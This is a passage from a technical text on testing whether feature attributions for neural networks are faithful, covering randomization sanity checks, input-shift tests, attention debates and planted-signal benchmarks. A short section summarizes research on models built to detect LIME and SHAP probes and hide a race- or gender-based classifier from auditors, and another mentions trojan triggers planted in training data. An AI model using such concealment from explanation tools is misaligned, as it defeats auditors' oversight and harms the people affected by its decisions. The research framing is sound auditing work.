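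The fourth test shows how easily people can misread a correct list. Removing credit history and utilization, the top two features by leave-one-out score, lowers the applicant's score by 4 points, the smallest drop for any pair of features. These two are therefore not the most important pair, but the list is still correct because it ranks features only by the effect of removing each one alone.

The duplicate-column example shows that an attribution can be faithful to the original model and still fail the last test, ROAR. ROAR may still be a good way to find out which measurements a hospital could stop collecting without making future models less accurate.

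Pixel flipping doesn't match any row in general, because its curve mixes the effects of removing many groups of different sizes. It is a necessary test in the special case where every feature contributes a fixed amount regardless of the others. Removing the largest contributions first then gives the greatest possible drop at every step. Any faithful ranking must therefore achieve the highest possible AOPC, and a lower result shows that the ranking is unfaithful, provided that the replacements do no other damage.

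A researcher can partly check whether a model meets this condition by removing each feature alone, adding up the drops, and comparing the sum with the drop from removing them all together. For the loan applicant the figures are 13.5 and 9.5, so the features clearly interact, and a poor AOPC can't refute either list. Equal figures would be encouraging but not conclusive, because interactions can cancel out. Suppose a model has two rules worth 4 points each, one that applies only when two problems are both present and another that applies when either of two other problems is present. For an applicant with all four problems, the first rule makes the sum 4 points too high and the second makes it 4 points too low, so the totals match even though the features interact.

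## Changing the model or the input and checking the explanation

Removal tests judge an attribution by what happens to the model's output. Researchers can instead change the model or the input and check what happens to the attribution. If they destroy what a model has learned, the attribution should change. If they change something that makes no difference to the model, the attribution should stay the same. These tests can show that an attribution is wrong, but passing them is weak evidence that its scores are true.

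### Scrambled weights and shuffled labels

An edge detector outlines the objects in a photograph without using a trained model at all. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, showed that its outlines look strikingly like the heatmaps from some popular explainers. To find out whether those heatmaps depended on the model, they introduced two randomization tests. The first scrambles the network's weights:

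1. Compute the attribution for an image on the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random values.
3. Recompute the attribution and measure its similarity to the original.
4. Randomize the next layer down as well, and continue until the whole network is random.

A variant randomizes one layer at a time and leaves the others intact. The second test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it has memorized more than 95 per cent of them. This network has learned nothing general about the images, so its attributions should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels. For example, if an attribution stayed the same when the network was trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, it couldn't be explaining how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

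The researchers tested both Inception v3, a large photograph classifier, and smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They measured similarity using rank correlation, with and without the signs of the scores, and two metrics of visual resemblance. One of these, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares two images patch by patch.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test. Guided BackProp and its combination with Grad-CAM failed, because their heatmaps hardly changed no matter how many layers were randomized. Guided BackProp sets negative values to zero as it passes the gradient back through the network. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, later confirmed a bug in the original code that had kept these heatmaps identical even when the early layers changed. With the bug fixed, Guided BackProp still failed in a narrower sense, since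 randomizing the last layer left its heatmap the same.

For gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, the result depended on the similarity measure. A bird's shape remained visible in the heatmap after the researchers had randomized several blocks of the network. The rank correlation stayed high when they ignored the signs of the attributions, but fell to about zero almost immediately when they included them.

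Sundararajan and Taly (2018), who had helped develop Integrated Gradients, replied to an earlier version of the study in *A Note about*. They traced the method's high correlations to two choices in the analysis, which ignored signs and counted pixels that had to score zero. Nearly 80 per cent of a typical digit image is black, and with a black baseline those pixels get zero from any network. Two long lists of random positive numbers that share zeros in 80 per cent of their places have a rank correlation of about 0.98. When Sundararajan and Taly counted only the non-black pixels, the correlation dropped to about 0.4, even with signs ignored. Multiplying the same image by two unrelated sets of random numbers gives about the same figure, so the remaining correlation came from the image, which is a factor in the method's formula.

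Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, also found that multiplying by the input carries the input's structure into the attribution, whatever the model's weights are. They add that the conclusions about images don't transfer directly to text.

### Why some heatmaps ignore the last layers

Guided BackProp is one of several methods that change the rules for passing a gradient back through a network. Sixt and colleagues found that most of the others, including the common versions of LRP, fail the weight test too, and they found a mathematical reason for the failure.

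Many of these methods start with a relevance score at the output and divide each unit's relevance among the units below it in proportion to their positive contributions. Each layer therefore multiplies the list of relevance scores by a matrix with no negative entries. Suppose every layer has two units. The first unit passes 70 per cent of its relevance to the first unit below and 30 per cent to the second, and the second unit passes 40 per cent to the first unit below and 60 per cent to the second. An explanation of "cat" starts with all the relevance on the first unit, and an explanation of "dog" starts with all of it on the second.

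| Layers passed | Shares for "cat" | Shares for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100%, 0% | 0%, 100% |
| 1 | 70%, 30% | 40%, 60% |
| 4 | 57.5%, 42.5% | 56.7%, 43.3% |

After four layers, the two explanations are nearly the same. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a rank-one matrix, which turns every starting list into a multiple of the same list. The last layers, which distinguish cat from dog, can then only rescale the heatmap. On a real image network, one version of LRP gave almost identical heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same picture.

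DeepLIFT was the only altered method that passed. It lets positive and negative contributions affect each other as they pass back through the layers, and when the researchers removed this mixing, it failed too. Guided BackProp fails for a different reason, since it isn't a linear operation and the theorem doesn't cover it.

In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) offer one explanation for both failures. They show that Guided BackProp, LRP and two related methods all filter out negative terms, which makes the heatmap resemble the input. In a random network with one hidden layer and enough units, the heatmap is approximately the input image. They conclude that these heatmaps represent the input information the model uses, rather than scores for the inputs. That may be a fair description, but accepting it means giving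 up the claim that the test refuted, which was that the heatmap shows how much each pixel mattered to the decision.

### Passing with noise

An explainer can pass both randomization tests and still give wrong attributions. For example, an explainer could convert a network's weights into one long number, seed a random-number generator with it, and report the output as attributions. Changing any weight would change every score, so the new attributions would have almost no similarity to the original ones, and the explainer would pass both tests. A less contrived explainer could compute the right scores for delinquency and inquiries in the loan model and then swap them. Its scores would also change whenever the weights did, but each would be assigned to the wrong feature.

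Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that this problem affects real comparisons. One factor in SSIM, for matching patches *A* and *B* of two heatmaps, is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and *C* is a small constant. If the heatmaps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero, which this test counts as an excellent result. The gradients of deep networks behave much like noise. A gradient method may therefore beat a smoother method partly because its heatmaps are noisier, and the test can't separate this from sensitivity to the weights.

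Adebayo and colleagues offered the tests as sanity checks to run before using a method, and hoped readers would not take them as a verdict on existing methods. Other researchers later used the similarity scores to rank explainers. Binder and colleagues advise against this and would use the test only to check whether randomization has an effect.

### How a faithful attribution can fail

An attribution method can fail the model randomization test because of the images used. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only object in its picture. A trained network should rely on the digit, and a random network may also respond to it because there is nothing else to respond to, so similar heatmaps for the two networks could both be right.

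Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks on which trained and random networks should differ. In one, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to pictures of digits, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the addition. In another, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. On these tasks, heatmaps from Guided BackProp, like those from plain gradients, changed with the network and highlighted the relevant object. They mostly compared example heatmaps by eye, so their results show that this can happen, but not how often.

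These results are consistent with those of Sixt and colleagues, because networks trained on different tasks can differ in their early layers as well as their last ones. Guided BackProp can therefore respond to a change of task and still ignore the last layer. Yona and Greenfeld conclude instead that requiring attributions to depend on the model may be too weak a test to separate the existing methods.

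Randomizing from the output downwards causes another problem, because the early layers stay unchanged for most of the test. If they don't respond to a patch of grass, no random layer above them can make the output depend on it, and a faithful attribution must give the grass a score near zero both before and after the randomization. Strong signals from the early layers also tend to stay important. If one unit has an activation of 10 and another has 1, and both receive random weights from a normal distribution centred on zero, the weaker unit makes the larger contribution only about 6 per cent of the time.

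Some networks also contain skip connections, which copy a signal past a layer unchanged. Binder and colleagues randomized a late layer of such a network and found that the network's scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original ones. The heatmap hardly changed, but the model's behaviour had hardly changed either, so a method could have done better on the test only by being less faithful.

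Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. Their first version averages each attribution over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing, so that noise counts for less. Gradient methods lost the most from this change, which supports the suspicion that noise had helped them. The second version drops the comparison of heatmaps. It sorts the scores into bins, calculates their entropy *ξ* (a measure of how evenly they spread over the bins), and reports how much the entropy rises when the whole network becomes random:

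$$\frac{\xi(\text{after}) - \xi(\text{before})}{\xi(\text{before})}$$

The reasoning is that a random network's output contains less information, so its explanation should look more disordered. This version of the test gave random attributions lower scores than the original did, though not always the lowest. It also ranked Guided BackProp above plain gradients and SmoothGrad, reversing the original result. Every method's explanations changed at least somewhat when the network was randomized, so Hedström and colleagues conclude that all the methods pass the yes-or-no test.

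However, an explainer can be faithful without entropy rising. For example, a linear model might have weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 and an input where every feature equals 1. With four equal bins, the correct attributions occupy one bin each. If randomizing the model produced weights of 5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, three of the four correct attributions would share a bin and the entropy would fall. The explainer would get a negative result even though its attributions were correct both times.

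The choice of similarity measure still affects results in recent work. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) introduces an image classifier that produces its own heatmaps, and reports two measures of how much those heatmaps changed after full randomization. Their cosine similarity with the originals was 0.963, which alone would suggest a clear failure, while the overlap between the top 10 per cent of patches was only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity is a poor measure for smooth heatmaps with no negative values. For example, the lists (1, 1.2) and (1.2, 1) rank their two features in opposite orders but have a cosine similarity of 0.98.

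In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), explanations from a method called SplitLRP kept a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals after the last three layers of an image network were randomized. The researchers acknowledge the known shortcomings of randomizing from the last layer backward and treat the result as one diagnostic among others, which seems right. The score is a good reason to check whether SplitLRP's explanations differ between classes, as Sixt and colleagues did for LRP, but it could also reflect the early layers, which the test left unchanged.

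### Adding a constant to every input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, proposed a test in which the attribution should *not* change. They add a constant to every input and adjust the network's first layer to cancel it. If a unit in that layer computes $w^\top x + b$ and every input moves by *m*, its new bias is

$$b_{\text{new}} = b - w^\top m$$

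The weights and all later calculations stay the same, so the new network produces the same output for each shifted input as the old network did for the original input.

We can run this test on the part of the loan model that adds 3 points for delinquency and 2.5 for inquiries. Suppose the lender's new software records "no" as 1 and "yes" as 2, instead of 0 and 1. The new bias of −5.5 offsets this change. An applicant with delinquency but no run of inquiries used to have the inputs (1, 0) and now has (2, 1). The score is still 3, because 6 + 2.5 − 5.5 = 3.

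| Attribution (delinquency, inquiries) | Old coding | New coding |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3, 2.5 | 3, 2.5 |
| Gradient times input | 3, 0 | 6, 2.5 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 3, 0 | 6, 2.5 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline "no problems" | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |

In two of the attributions, inquiries that never happened now count against the applicant. Kindermans and colleagues found the same pattern in a network for handwritten digits when they shifted the pixel values from [0, 1] to [−1, 0]. Plain gradients and Guided BackProp passed, gradient times input failed, and Integrated Gradients passed or failed depending on its baseline.

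The natural reply is that the baseline should shift too. A baseline of (0, 0) meant "no problems" under the old coding, but it describes no possible applicant under the new one. The baseline in the last row keeps the old meaning instead of the old numbers, and the attribution does not change. The same reply covers a harder case, in which Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard pattern to every digit. With a uniform black baseline, the checkerboard appeared in the heatmap. But a blank picture in the shifted data is a checkerboard, so a baseline with the same meaning as before would have to be a checkerboard too.

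This seems a good defence of Integrated Gradients, but it only works for someone who knows how the data were prepared and which values represent absence. Gradient times input can't use it because its reference is fixed at zero. Implementation invariance doesn't apply here, since the old and new networks compute different functions and match only when each receives its own version of the data. Guided BackProp's success also shows that the test is narrow. The shift leaves every weight unchanged, so the test can't reveal that a method ignores the last layer.

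### The dispute over attention

The input-shift test relies on a pair of models with matching outputs. Researchers used such pairs for a different purpose in a dispute about attention. Attention is a mechanism in language models that gives each word a weight and uses the weights to combine the words' internal representations. People often read these weights as an explanation of the output.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) objected to treating attention weights as explanations of a model's predictions. They found that the weights often correlated only weakly with gradients and leave-one-out scores. They also often found very different weights that left a trained model's output almost unchanged. They argued that the actual weights can't be said to explain a prediction if very different weights would have led to the same one.

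Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that a model learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so replacing the weights for one input at a time doesn't produce a model that anyone would have trained. They therefore trained complete rival models to match the original's predictions while using different attention. This worked to some extent, but the rival weights were less useful than the original ones when the researchers built them into a simpler model. They also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

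Two models can produce the same output and still need different attributions. Suppose a film review contains the words "superb" and "moving", each with an internal value of 2, and the model's output is the weighted sum of these values. Model A gives the words attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1, while model B gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Both return 2. If we set the value of "superb" to 0, A's output falls by 1.8 and B's by only 0.2. In each model, the attention weights correctly show which word affects the output more.

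The models in this example agree on the original review and disagree on altered ones. If they agreed on every input, like the two loan programs that check credit history and utilization in different orders, their attention weights could still describe a difference in internal computation, but not in behaviour. So before using a matched pair to refute an explanation, a researcher needs to say which inputs the models agree on and whether the explanation is about behaviour or internal computation, because searching for alternative weights on a single input establishes neither.

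### Hiding a model from its explainer

In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack and colleagues built models designed to deceive these two explanation methods. LIME and SHAP rely on altered inputs, many of which look unlike real data. The researchers trained a detector to recognize these inputs and combined it with two classifiers. The system used a biased classifier, which decided by race or gender, for records the detector classified as real, and a harmless one for records it classified as artificial. The system's decisions about real people matched the biased classifier's, but the explanations often ranked an irrelevant feature first.

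Whether those explanations were unfaithful depends on what they are meant to describe. They could be quite accurate summaries of how the system responds to LIME's and SHAP's altered inputs, but they were badly wrong about how it treats applicants. An auditor cares about the treatment of applicants and could catch this particular trick by changing only the race in real records, provided that the detector still classified the new records as real.

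Dombrowski and colleagues manipulated the input instead, in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019). They changed photographs too slightly for people to notice, kept the network's output almost constant, and made the heatmap resemble a target of their choice. They traced the weakness to the strong curvature of the network's function. A one-feature model shows how this can happen:

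$$f(t) = t + 0.001\,\sin(5000t)$$

The output never differs from *t* by more than 0.001, but the gradient ranges from −4 to 6, and moving the input by about 0.0006 can take it from one extreme to the other. The gradient is correct at every point because the model does have these tiny, steep ripples. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 gives the total change in output, which is close to *t* and hardly changes over the same small shift in input.

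### Is robustness necessary?

Many researchers want attributions to be robust, meaning that similar inputs get similar attributions. This can't be a general requirement for faithfulness, because a steady gradient would be false for the ripple model. Requiring robustness only where the output is steady doesn't solve the problem. Two nearly identical applicants on either side of a $50,000 income need different attributions, because the lender switches from delinquency to inquiries at that point.

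What faithfulness does require is that an attribution change no more than the quantity it claims to report. For leave-one-out scores, this gives an exact limit. If *x* and *z* are two inputs, and $x^{\setminus i}$ and $z^{\setminus i}$ are the same inputs with feature *i* at its baseline, then

$$|\phi_i(x) - \phi_i(z)| \le |f(x) - f(z)| + |f(x^{\setminus i}) - f(z^{\setminus i})|$$

If the scores change by more than this limit, at least one of them is wrong. The scores for the $50,000 lender stay within the limit because removing delinquency changes the decision for one applicant but not the other. A test that compares only *f(x)* with *f(z)* would not account for this difference and would reject a correct explanation.

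Instability is harder to justify when it comes from the explainer alone. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, found that many methods are highly sensitive to their own settings, and that even a new random seed can produce a different explanation of the same prediction. Average accuracy over a dataset didn't reveal this sensitivity. Since the model and input are unchanged, if both explanations are meant to measure the same quantity but give different scores, at least one contains an error.

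Bansal and colleagues also found that explanations were steadier for classifiers trained to ignore small changes in pixels, which suggests that some of the instability comes from the models. Kokhlikyan and colleagues replaced sharp-cornered components of a network with smoother ones, and the explanations scored better on infidelity. Both remedies change the model, whereas SmoothGrad leaves it as it is. For the ripple model, SmoothGrad gives a steady value near 1 if its noise is wider than the ripples. That value is a good estimate of the average slope nearby, but it is wrong about the effect of a very small change at a point where the gradient is −4.

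## Building a model whose answer is known

Nobody knows the true attribution scores for an ordinary neural network, but researchers can build a model so that they know in advance which features it must use. A *known-answer test* runs an explainer on such a model and compares the explainer's attribution with the known features. The test is only as good as the evidence that the model uses those features, and some early tests lacked that evidence.

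### Planting a signal and destroying the rest

Suppose a hospital trains a network to detect cancer on X-rays, some of which come from a cancer centre that stamps the time in the corner of every image. Because the centre sees more cancer, the network might learn to use the stamp to make its predictions. But it might instead reach high accuracy from the tumours alone, in which case a faithful attribution should assign the stamp no importance. Adding a stamp to the training data therefore isn't enough to establish what the correct attribution is.

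Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found this mistake in an earlier benchmark of dogs and birds, which gave each animal its own background and assumed that the network would use only the background. When they trained a network on the same data, it was accurate with the animal alone, with the background alone, and with both. Their own procedure removes the alternative:

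1. Keep each image's label with probability *r* and flip it otherwise. A classifier that uses only the original content can then expect an accuracy of at most *r* or 1 − *r*, whichever is larger. If *r* is 0.5, the labels are coin tosses.
2. Change part of the image according to its new label, for instance by adding a watermark to every positive image.

A network that clearly beats the limit must be using the planted change, because it would be very unlikely to score that high by luck. For example, if *r* is 0.5 and the test set has 200 images, a network that ignores the change has less than one chance in $10^{43}$ of getting 190 right.

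The key also has to allow for a signal's absence. If positive images have a watermark along the top edge and negative images have one along the bottom, a network could look only at the top and answer "negative" when it finds nothing there. A faithful attribution would then mark an empty strip. Zhou and colleagues therefore include in the key every pixel that any of the possible changes would alter, whether or not this particular image has changed there. They measure the share of the total attribution that falls in this region *R*:

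$$\mathrm{Attr\%}(R) = \frac{\sum_{i\in R}|\phi_i|}{\sum_{i}|\phi_i|}$$

For a nearly perfect network trained with *r* = 0.5, the share should be close to 1.

### Birds and beer reviews

The researchers collected 1,200 photographs of each of eight bird species, in four pairs that are easy to confuse. They altered photographs in five ways: blurring, brightness, hue, pixel noise and a watermark. They trained 100 networks, each on one pair and one kind of change, and 70 per cent of them exceeded 95 per cent accuracy. They used these networks to test plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP.

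None of the five explainers consistently put nearly all its attribution in the right region. SHAP did best, putting an average of 69 per cent in regions that covered 40 per cent of the image. Random scores would put about 40 per cent there. The explainers often did better when a watermark was present than when its absence was the reason for the prediction. The share of attribution in the right region should have risen with a network's accuracy during training, but it rose clearly only for SHAP on watermarks. SHAP also found large watermarks more easily than small ones, although people most need help with the artefacts they would overlook.

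In another experiment, the researchers raised *r* from 0.5 towards 1, so that the bird became informative again. They used Shapley values to calculate how much credit the planted signal should keep. Suppose *r* is 0.8 and the network is always right. With the signal alone, accuracy is 1; with the bird alone, it is at most 0.8; and with neither, it is 0.5. Adding the signal first raises accuracy by 0.5, and adding it second raises it by at least 0.2. The signal's average contribution is therefore at least 0.35, which is 70 per cent of the total gain of 0.5. SHAP's scores for watermarks fell as *r* rose, as they should, but there was no such trend for the other kinds of change. This comparison is weaker evidence than the others, because the Shapley calculation divides up accuracy over a whole dataset, while the explainers divide up the score for one image.

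The measure is also strict. If a watermark covers 5 per cent of an image and each of its pixels scores 1, while every other pixel scores 0.05, only 51 per cent of the attribution falls on the watermark, even though it would stand out immediately in the heatmap. A low share shows that the scores are not in proportion to what the network used, but the brightest area may still be the important one.

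For text, Zhou and colleagues gave random labels to 12,000 beer reviews, then changed every article to "the" in the reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. A classifier with attention reached over 97 per cent accuracy, which it could only do by using the articles. The articles made up 7.9 per cent of the words and received 8.6 per cent of the attention. In a harder version, only the articles in the second half of each review matched the label, and those in the first half were random. Over 11 training runs, the informative articles received an average of 12.0 per cent of the attention and the uninformative ones 12.6 per cent.

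These figures are strong evidence against reading attention weights as scores for input words, but they don't show that the weights misdescribe the network's internal computation. This classifier applies attention to internal representations, and an earlier layer has already mixed information from neighbouring words into them. Information about "the" can therefore end up in the representation at another word's position.

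Models that select a few words and pass only those to a classifier did much better on the reviews. In the easier version, nearly all of them chose articles almost perfectly. In the harder version, they still chose almost only articles, but some were the random ones, which gave the classifier no useful information.

### Shortcuts in text

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted rules in real text by adding made-up tokens to copies of film reviews and online comments. The tokens determined the label of each copy, while the original texts kept their labels. In the simplest rule, a single token determines the label. In the "token in context" rule, that token counts only if a second special token is also present. In the "ordered pair" rule, the label depends on which of two tokens comes first. Real models learn similar rules. Earlier researchers had found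 review classifiers that largely ignored the rest of the text when it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10".

To check that a network had learned the rule, the researchers tested it on texts that all contained the planted tokens. It scored at least 99.7 per cent, while a network trained on the original data scored 50 per cent, so nothing else in these texts indicated the label. They then measured precision, the share of planted tokens among the one or two tokens (depending on the rule) that an explainer ranked highest. The table gives the results on long film reviews for an older recurrent network (LSTM) and BERT.

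| Explainer | LSTM: single, context, ordered | BERT: single, context, ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (vector length) | 1.00, 0.50, 0.52 | 0.99, 0.87, 0.96 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00, 0.35, 0.81 | 0.59, 0.35, 0.50 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.99, 0.67, 0.80 | 0.59, 0.35, 0.50 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 1.00, 0.66, 0.80 | 0.99, 0.77, 0.71 |

Every explainer in the table almost always found the single token in the LSTM, but all of them did worse on the two-token rules. The plain gradient was the best explainer for BERT but among the worst for the LSTM.

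Small settings mattered as much as the choice of explainer. A word's gradient is a list of numbers, one for each dimension of its internal representation, and a researcher has to reduce the list to one score. For BERT and the single token, using the list's length as a vector (the square root of the sum of its squares) gave a precision of 0.99, but using its average gave about 0.4. Averaging lets large positive and negative numbers cancel, as 3 and −3 do. Changing the baseline of Integrated Gradients from zeros to BERT's mask token raised precision from 0.59 to 0.99, while changing it to the padding token lowered it to 0.28. These figures come from one training run per network, so small differences may not mean much.

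A precision of 0.5 on a two-token rule could mean that the explainer found only one of the tokens, or that the network needed only one. If every test text contains an ordered pair, a network could get every label right from the first token alone. Bastings and colleagues discouraged this shortcut by adding single tokens to some of the original training texts without changing the labels, but high accuracy alone can't rule it out.

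### Setting the weights by hand

In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) start from this gap between planted features and used features. They planted relevant objects in both the centre and the edge of an image, trained a network to 100 per cent accuracy, and found that it used only the objects at the edge. An attribution that ignored the centre would have been faithful to the network, but it would have been scored as wrong against the full set of planted objects.

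They therefore chose every weight themselves. Their main network reports which of several colours covers the most pixels in an image. It recognizes a colour by its three whole-number values for red, green and blue, using only the operations of an ordinary image network. If ReLU(*x*) is *x* when *x* is positive and 0 otherwise, then

$$I_{>i}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\bigr)$$

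is 1 for whole numbers above *i* and 0 for the rest. To detect the number 5, the network subtracts $I_{>5}$ from $I_{>4}$. For an input of 5 this gives 1 − 0 = 1, and for an input of 7 it gives 1 − 1 = 0. Three such detectors identify a colour, and later layers count the matching pixels. One version has 17 layers and about 675,000 weights, roughly half as many as a small conventional image network.

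Every pixel of a counted colour matters equally, and the background doesn't matter. Zhang and colleagues compared each attribution with this known answer using the F1 score, which is high only if most of the attribution falls on relevant pixels and the attribution covers most of those pixels. They set the passing score at 0.5.

| Explainer | Result |
|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, occlusion | Pass with the true background colour as baseline, fail with black |
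| LIME | Passes or fails depending on how software first divides the image into regions |
| DeepSHAP | Passes if signs are ignored, fails on positive or negative scores alone |
| Grad-CAM and two other smooth methods | Pass for positive scores, against a blurred key |

The true background was a very dark grey (20 out of 255), so the black baseline that failed was only slightly wrong. On an ordinary photograph nobody knows the right baseline, and a person could not tell from the heatmap that it was off by this much. DeepSHAP found the right pixels but often gave them the wrong sign, which is more troubling because the method is meant to distinguish features that raise the score from those that lower it.

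### Strings with known rules

Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, let a small network learn its own weights on a task with few possible solutions. They generated strings from a formal grammar, corrupted some of them slightly, and trained the network until it could always tell valid strings from corrupted ones. In the simplest language, a string is valid if its first two symbols are the same, whatever symbols follow, so "aabcb" is valid and "cabcb" is not.

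Because validity depends on comparing two symbols, the researchers tested explainers that score pairs of features instead of single ones. They ranked each symbol's partners by score and converted the correct partner's rank to a number between 0 and 1, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is about what random scoring would give. With zeros as the baseline, no method got above 0.83. With valid strings as baselines, four of the five methods tested this way got 1.00, but the fifth, Archipelago, fell to 0.24. With corrupted strings as baselines, Archipelago rose to 1.00 and one of the others fell to 0.31.

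A second language consisted of correctly nested round and square brackets, and the best baseline for it replaced each bracket with the other type. With this baseline, two methods scored perfectly and a third scored 0.999, while all three scored below 0.7 with a baseline of zeros. But the swap requires knowing the grammar, and it has no obvious counterpart in English.

Jumelet and Zuidema then tested RoBERTa, a language model trained to judge whether English sentences are acceptable. They checked whether the strongest interactions joined words that a grammar parser also joins. A baseline of zeros, which had done poorly on the brackets, now gave some of the best results, up to 0.75. Either the formal languages had failed to predict which settings would work, or RoBERTa relied less on grammatical links than expected. The researchers can't tell which, because they have no known correct answers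 for English.

### Hospital tags and trojans

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested both networks that relied on a planted signal and networks that ignored it, a control that most known-answer tests lack. The signals were a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background, in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. They counted a network as relying on a signal if adding it to images from other classes switched more than 85 per cent of the predictions to the class paired with the signal, and as ignoring it if less than 10 per cent switched.

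They then compared heatmaps of tagged images with an ideal heatmap that marked only the tag. The table gives the average similarity for the dog photographs, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided BackProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network relies on the tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Network ignores the tag | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

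All four explainers look fairly good on the networks in the top row, but much less so once the bottom row is included. When the network ignored the tag, the heatmaps still marked it almost as strongly, and plain gradients marked it slightly more strongly. A bright tag in a dog photograph was therefore very weak evidence that the network used it. The gap was wider for hand X-rays, where Integrated Gradients scored 0.67 and 0.46. All the explainers did poorly on the blurred background.

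The researchers also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some participants were warned that the classifier might rely on a spurious signal. When it did rely on one, the median answer in both groups was 4 without explanations and 3 with SmoothGrad heatmaps. Only participants who were warned and saw scores for named concepts instead of heatmaps rejected the classifier, with a median of 2.

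This is a poor result for anyone hoping to use heatmaps to discover unknown problems, but not all of it is evidence that the heatmaps are unfaithful. If an X-ray has no tag, a faithful heatmap has no tag to mark. People may also see a correct heatmap and not realize that the marked area is a problem.

Trojans provide another way to make a key. Researchers add a small pattern, called a trigger, to some of the training images and give those images the same chosen label, so the network learns to give that label whenever the trigger is present. They then compare each explainer's heatmap with the trigger's outline, which is the answer key. In one comparison of 16 explainers, most usually came closer to the outline than an edge detector did, but all except one almost always did worse than a blank heatmap.

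Part of this poor result comes from the scoring, which used the average difference between the heatmap and the outline. If a trigger covers 4 per cent of an image, a blank heatmap is wrong by 1 on those pixels and right everywhere else, so its average error is 0.04. A heatmap that shows exactly where the trigger is, giving it a perfect 1 and every other pixel 0.05, does worse, with an average error of 0.048.

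### From planted signals to natural ones

The main objection to known-answer tests is that planted signals are unlike the features that ordinary models use, so success on them may not carry over. In the results above, explainers that always found a single planted token often missed half of a two-token rule in the same kind of network, and SHAP did better with watermarks than with other changes to the same photographs. If success doesn't carry over from one planted signal to a slightly harder one, there is little reason to expect it to carry over to the features of a tumour or a sarcastic review. Zhang and colleagues also concede that their hand-set network doesn't fully resemble a trained one.

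The usual reply is that failure on a constructed model still counts against an explainer. People present most explainers as working on any model of a certain kind, and one such model on which an explainer fails is enough to refute that claim. An explainer that can't find a watermark when the network could be using nothing else needs a special defence before anyone relies on it in a hospital.

This reply is right about the general claim, but it doesn't show that the explainer is wrong about a particular loan model. A lender doesn't need a method that works on every network. Planted signals also aren't always easy to attribute. A slight change of hue across a large part of a photograph may be harder to attribute than a tumour with a clear edge, and the absence of a signal is harder still. A failure is therefore a strong reason to doubt an explainer only on similar models and signals.

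Zhou and colleagues suggest a more practical use, in which developers prepare to explain a real model by training similar ones that must use certain known features, then checking whether the explainer finds them. A hospital worried that its model relies on timestamps, for example, could plant timestamps in the data used to train the similar models. This would provide fairly good evidence about whether the explainer can detect timestamps, but not about artefacts that nobody had thought of.

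### A feature that helps but predicts nothing

Even a failed test shows that an attribution is wrong only if the answer key is correct, which is debatable for some of the bird photographs. Suppose the planted change brightens one patch of a photograph. A patch may also be bright because the photographer took the picture at noon, so a sensible network would compare the patch with its surroundings. The surroundings alone carry no information about the randomly assigned label, but using them makes the prediction more accurate, and the answer key still counts them as irrelevant.

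A feature like this, called a *suppressor variable*, has no relationship with the target (the quantity the model is trained to predict) but helps the model cancel noise in another feature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. A disease might be related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure depends on age, a model can predict the disease better if it adjusts blood pressure for age. A doctor who saw a high score for age might wrongly conclude that older people were more likely to have the disease.

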